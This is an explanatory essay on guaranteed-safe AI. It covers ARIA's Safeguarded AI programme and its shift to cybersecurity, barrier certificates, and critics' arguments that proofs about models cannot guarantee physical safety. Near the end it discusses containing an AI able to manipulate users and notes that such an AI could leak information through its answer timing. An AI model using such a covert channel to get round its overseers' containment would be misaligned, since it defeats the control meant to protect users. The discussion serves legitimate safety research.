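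The plan's example specification is more ambitious than keeping a car from hitting a wall. It requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. To check this, the world model must predict both what happens with the AI and what would have happened without it.

A later revision of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) sets the programme's targets on the framework's scales at levels 2 to 4 for world models and levels 6 to 9 for verifiers. It also calls for a backup policy that performs worse than the main one but is provably safe in a wider variety of situations.

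Dalrymple required the demonstration to be in an area that scientists already understand, where they can take the measurements they need and where small differences at the start don't make the outcome unpredictable. These conditions are sensible for a first demonstration, but they favour areas in which accurate world models are easiest to build. Success in one of them would be little evidence that the approach would work for a kitchen robot.

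ARIA planned the applications in two phases. Its August call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for preparatory work until March 2026. The teams would find out what users need, collect data, write models and specifications by hand, and create test problems of increasing difficulty. Two to four teams would then share about £8 million more to build working systems. The stretch goal was for an operator to use one in practice by 2028. ARIA left out verified software because experts already considered it possible and valuable.

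Nine teams received funding for the first phase. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the projects. One, SAGEflex, concerns using reinforcement learning to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. The team planned to write safety specifications, test problems and a software platform. According to the University of Oxford, the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting reinforcement learning.

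### The turn to cybersecurity

The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA had offered a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning part, with a deadline of 1 October, but cancelled it before choosing a winner. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, so a specialised team seemed much less valuable. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed.

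ARIA then also cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications. In a notice on its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA explains that the applications were meant to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. This rationale depended on the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, which ARIA now considers falsified. ARIA also judged that cybersecurity had the most urgent need for reliable AI tools. It let the first-phase teams finish and considered extensions for a few of them.

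The new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that she changed the plan because AI had progressed faster than expected and a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. She moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and made cybersecurity the first application. As a precedent, she cites an earlier DARPA programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

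Certificates are still part of the plan. Ammann lists barrier functions, control barrier functions and supermartingales among the types of proof that the programme's software should handle. For later work on physical systems, she describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers all three together. She expects to move into areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

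Ammann also expects that AI can search for learned certificates where people can't write them by hand, and that checking a certificate will take far less computation than finding it. Checking can still take a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues' solver was slow with three state variables, and a power grid has far more.

ARIA cites the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks as its reasons, not failed certificates. The change is therefore not evidence against barrier methods, but it removed the planned tests of whether such guarantees work for physical infrastructure. Software is also an easier case, partly because, as ARIA noted in the 2024 call, a proof about software hardly needs a separate world model, and a processor follows its instructions much more predictably than a tyre grips a road. Even processors don't match their models perfectly, and Dalrymple and colleagues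 mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The first-phase results that ARIA highlights come from SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA had asked for this preparatory work, which doesn't include a certified controller running a real plant.

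Mathematical work on certificates continues in the tools part of the programme. The active theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list include a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates and an Oxford project on certifying AI agents in the world.

On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a call for cybersecurity projects, with a first cut-off date of 31 October. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software. Applicants must state clearly which assumptions each proof relies on and which kinds of attack it covers.

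## Can a proof about a model count as a guarantee about the world?

ARIA can require applicants to list the assumptions behind each proof, but listing an assumption doesn't make it true. Some critics conclude that a proof can't guarantee anything about a machine. Their argument is short:

1. A proof establishes facts about things that symbols define, such as equations.
2. A car is a physical object, and no set of symbols defines it.
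3. So no proof establishes a fact about a car.

The argument is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. The barrier theorem shows that a car that obeys the nominal model never hits the wall. To conclude that a particular car won't hit the wall, engineers also need evidence that it obeys the model, which only measurements can provide. Engineers reason about bridges in the same way. They calculate that beams of a certain strength will carry the load, and they test steel samples to find out whether the beams are that strong. The calculation and tests can't prove that the bridge will stand, but they give people good reason to drive across it.

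If a guarantee has to be as certain as a theorem, there are no guarantees about machines. If a guarantee can instead combine a proof with evidence that the model covers the machine, its strength depends on that evidence, which is much easier to collect for a bridge than for a busy street.

### From programs to robots

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can't settle how a running program will behave. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and what it does depends on the chip, the power supply and everything else that can affect them.

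In *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling* (2016), a paper about machines controlled by software, the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee argues that scientists look for a model that matches a thing, whereas engineers build a thing that matches a model. Engineers can therefore make the missing premise true in some cases. A factory can scrap every brake that falls short of 8 m/s², and a warehouse owner can keep the floor clean, but nobody can make rain or pedestrians match a model.

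People with very different views on AI safety accept that a proof about a model is not a guarantee about the world. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) supports using proofs to protect critical software, but stresses that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches the world. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers get it wrong once. He writes in a footnote that mathematics can't, even in principle, prove an AI safe.

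### Provable safety and its critic

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make much stronger claims than most work on barrier certificates. They want to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) that provably meets requirements people specify. They argue that AI tools will soon make this feasible, and that it is the only way to guarantee such AI is safe and controlled. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make dangerous sequences.

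*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects, including one to derive every engineering discipline's rules from fundamental physics. In the discussion below the list, Omohundro says that the most important infrastructure should come with a proof that it withstands any attack that the laws of physics allow.

Andrew Dickson attacked these ideas in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He gives five reasons to expect no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term:

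- **Proofs apply to symbols.** At best, engineers will get guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour, over short periods.
- **The worst threats are too complex to model.** According to Dickson, predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells.
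- **Nobody can measure the initial conditions.** A simulation of a body has to start from a detailed description of one. A Google team spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
- **AI will help too late.** It will speed up the proving, but Dickson sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and measurements.
- **Users can't check that a proof describes their machine.** The machine in front of them may contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door.

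Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain bugs in the landing software. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. He says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

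The braking car's proof applies only to equations, as Dickson says. But it requires only that h ≥ 0 at the start, not a complete description of the initial conditions. A rough measurement can establish this single inequality about distance and speed if the car is far enough from the wall.

Later results on AI assistance fit Dickson's distinction between proving and modelling. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write code together with a proof that it meets a specification, they succeeded in 82% of cases in one programming language and 27% in another. This progress is rapid, but it concerns software and doesn't show that AI can find out how a wet road behaves.

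### One proposal or several?

A reader of Dickson's essay complained in a comment that he criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims and then assumes that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues is essentially the same. The complaint is fair, because the framework accepts a limit on the probability of harm, and an argument against certainty doesn't refute that. The framework also adds a monitor and a backup system, and allows for uncertainty in the model.

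The reader also objected that Dickson had made the DNA proposal harder than it was. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers Dickson and other critics in detail, and Omohundro explains the DNA proposal in the comments. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesiser from making any others. He never meant for a computer to work out which sequences are safe for people.

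Comparing a sequence with a list is a problem about symbols, so a proof can settle it. It remains an empirical question whether the board has permitted something harmful and whether someone can bypass the gatekeeper by tampering with the machine. Omohundro wants hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys, but whether a real sensor detects every kind of tampering is also an empirical question.

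Similarly, the proof for the kitchen robot's barrier filter shows that the gripper stays out of the forbidden space, but a person or a language model has to decide which space to forbid.

### Does the model allow everything the machine can do?

Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. Her main reply is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that only places the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. A sound over-approximation is true in this sense, so a proof about it also covers the real system.

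This is logically correct, and robust barrier certificates depend on it. But that a car's brakes always slow it at between 5 and 9 m/s² is a claim about brakes and roads. A single stop at 4 m/s² would refute it, and even a thousand stops above 5 m/s² would only make it more believable for similar roads.

Ammann's own example shows the difference between a useful model and a sound one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the engineers represented it with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players, so the springs modeled the rubber well enough for winning. But Ammann notes that nobody has certified a bound on the springs' error, and without one the model isn't known to be an over-approximation.

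Her reply to Dickson's virus example has the same structure. She says scientists can guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Being this cautious would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The calculation is far smaller than the one Dickson demands, though she acknowledges that the wider defence system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. It also guarantees less, because DNA can do harm in other ways. Dickson mentions inserting a sequence directly into a human cell.

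### When the model allows too much

Engineers can make a model more credible by having it cover a wider range of possible behavior, but if that range is too wide, the safety filter can't approve any command. For example, if the model includes the possibility that the brakes won't slow the car, no command is guaranteed to keep a moving car from hitting a wall ahead.

People make this problem much worse. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 m to the side of the car's path and may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, as in the framework's suggestion. The pedestrian could be in front of the car in half a second. Suppose also that the car reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s² but can't swerve.

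1. At speed v, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop.
2. In half a second, it covers v/2 metres.
3. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is closer than v²/16 but further away than v/2, the car can neither stop in time nor get past first.
4. Such distances exist unless v²/16 ≤ v/2, which means that v can be at most 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

For a pedestrian s metres from the path who moves at up to w metres per second, the limit is 16s/w. These are the highest speeds at which the front of the car provably never hits the pedestrian while moving:

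| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Walking, up to 2 m/s | Running, up to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 58 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 1 m | 29 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 0.5 m | 14 km/h | 6 km/h |

The walking column isn't sound because pedestrians sometimes run, and the running column isn't sound because many people can run faster than 5 m/s for a few seconds. Under a sound model, cars would have to slow almost to a halt beside every crowded pavement. Human drivers go faster because they predict that most people won't leap into the road, but a model that relies on that prediction doesn't cover every case.

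Some requirements can't be met at any speed. For example, a car can't always stay at least 1 m from every pedestrian, because someone may walk up to it while it is standing in a queue of traffic, and no command would keep them apart. The designer has to weaken the requirement, for example by requiring only that the car be stationary when contact occurs. This weaker rule is reasonable, but it allows the car to stop on a railway crossing.

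Well-understood machines can also have a milder form of this problem. The bound on the truck's late braking was wide enough to cover every error the researchers had recorded, but the guarantee still allowed a collision. The real Segway did better because its camera's error bound of 0.4 m left most of its 2 m of space usable. Over-approximation can give useful results on real machines, but somebody has to check each time whether the bound is true and tight enough.

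### Probabilities and short periods

Dickson says that most advocates hope to prove failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that there are other options besides certainty and mere estimates. A proof can also show that the probability of failure is at most 1%, or that a calculation will approach a correct limit if it runs long enough.

A proven probability still depends on the probabilities in the model. Suppose the car is safe on dry roads, and the model gives each road a 1% chance of being wet. The engineers can then prove that the car crashes on at most 1% of its approaches to a wall. In a month when 30% of roads are wet, it could crash on 30% of them, even though the proof is correct.

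Claims about probabilities are harder to refute than claims about worst cases. A single stop at 4 m/s² disproves the claim that the brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s². But if the claim is that at most 1% of stops fall below 5 m/s², three such stops in 100 are only weak evidence against it, because three or more would occur about 8% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 1%.

Ammann's reply about time is more convincing for vehicles. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, and Ammann answers that short periods can be enough. If a car has a safe backup plan, each check only has to show that the car could still stop after coasting for another tenth of a second. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the check covers 2.6 seconds: 0.1 seconds of coasting and 2.5 of braking. Each check starts from a fresh measurement, so prediction errors don't build up over the journey. But the model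 has to be right for every check, and there are 36,000 checks in an hour.

The approach also needs a safe state that the system can reach quickly, as a car can by stopping. A guarantee that covers only a short time would be much less useful for the framework's medical adviser, because a patient can't undo taking a drug.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A company that tests a robot for a month and then sells it assumes that customers' homes resemble the test homes. In her view, guaranteed-safe AI has the advantage of making its assumptions explicit, so people can examine and correct them.

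The verified racing cars partly support this. Their sensor model assumed that every laser ray stops at the wall, and the researchers could trace the crashes to that assumption. The cause would have been harder to find with an untested neural network and no model. But the assumption was already stated before the cars crashed, and the researchers still used it in the proof.

Other assumptions don't appear in a model at all. An auditor could check every equation for a gripper moving freely, find them all correct and still not notice that they leave out the table it is about to touch.

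Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. Designers who prove that a circuit's logic is correct normally assume that reading one row does not change the others. He concludes that the proofs should include the electromagnetic physics of the chip. He also warns that an attacker could tamper with the manufacture of steel beams so that a mechanical engineer's usual formulas no longer apply.

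Adding more detailed physics to the model fixes a known gap, but designers have to discover the gap first. This is more urgent when the system faces an intelligent attacker who, unlike rain, looks for the one condition the engineers forgot.

Explicit assumptions also don't solve Dickson's problem of matching the proof to the machine. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that a car runs the safety filter the engineers verified, but not that its brake pads are still thick enough.

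### A bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic but gives his own views, attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework paper and declined their offer to make him a co-author. In reply to Ammann, he calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. A vacuous over-approximation is true but useless, like a model in which the brakes might do nothing.

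He also complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the need for guarantees about current or near-future AI when they argue that the approach is important. He argues that safety also depends on the people and institutions around a machine. He asks what a model and a specification for a biology laboratory would look like if they had to block dangerous work without blocking research that protects people.

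One of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects gave him something definite to bet on. They proposed designing a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. *What's the deal with evals* (2024), a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI, lists what that would take: a model of basic physics, a formal description of the parts and how they fit together, and a simulated adversary. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt it or that it would fail, and Ben Goldhaber took the other side. They agreed on these terms:

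- Hatfield-Dodds stakes $10,000 and Goldhaber $1,000.
- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design showing that the lock can't be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
- Otherwise, Goldhaber wins if by the end of 2027 experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. If an attempt succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick it can study it beforehand.
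- If no one makes a credible attempt on a verified lock, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.

At these odds, Goldhaber should expect to profit if he thinks his chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, and the discussion page showed no settlement in July 2026. The first deadline is still almost three months away.

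A lock is a fair test in some ways because it is small and rigid, it contains no neural network, and its designers choose every part. But "pick" is hard to define. One reader asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count. The set of permitted tools corresponds to the set of disturbances in a barrier certificate, and the proof covers no tool outside it. Omohundro proposes separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a tool in the keyhole cannot reveal anything about the right key. This might defeat a whole class of tools.

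If Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet because nobody built a lock, that will be weak evidence that such proofs are impossible and stronger evidence that the field was slow to produce physical demonstrations. A verified lock that experts failed to open would be more informative, but it wouldn't show that anyone could do the same for a street full of people.

### Where the two sides differ

Critics and defenders agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Dickson expects formal verification to make cars and drones safer, partly through proofs that on-board computers produce about approximate models. Hatfield-Dodds wants to use formal tools alongside tests and experiments. Ammann considers the approach best suited to areas that scientists understand well and where small differences don't grow chaotically, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't claim that it solves every AI risk,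 and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

For a warehouse robot on a clean floor, all three could accept a barrier certificate together with measurements of wheel slip, but they might still disagree about calling the result a guarantee. One supporter who works on guaranteed-safe AI describes the approach as one of several protective layers, each with holes like a slice of Swiss cheese, and says the name is a misnomer if others share this view.

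The main disagreement is about settings that include people. Ammann hopes to use the approach to contain AI systems that are clever enough to manipulate their users. A reader asked her how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Her partial answer was that if the AI must prove its solution is both correct and unique, it can only give that solution or stay silent, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

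Another reader extended this into a model of people in which nobody can be manipulated by fewer than N bits. The model is simple and might be true for a small N. But the same reader noted that no one knows a safe value of N, and that the AI could send extra information through the time it takes to answer. The restriction would also rule out most of what people use AI for, since few useful questions have a single provably correct answer.

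The sides also disagree about how much valuable work falls within closed domains. Ammann thinks there is more than people expect, and that many narrow applications could add up to a large amount. A critic asked for what share of economically valuable work anyone could verify both correctness and uniqueness, but no one in the discussion gave a figure.
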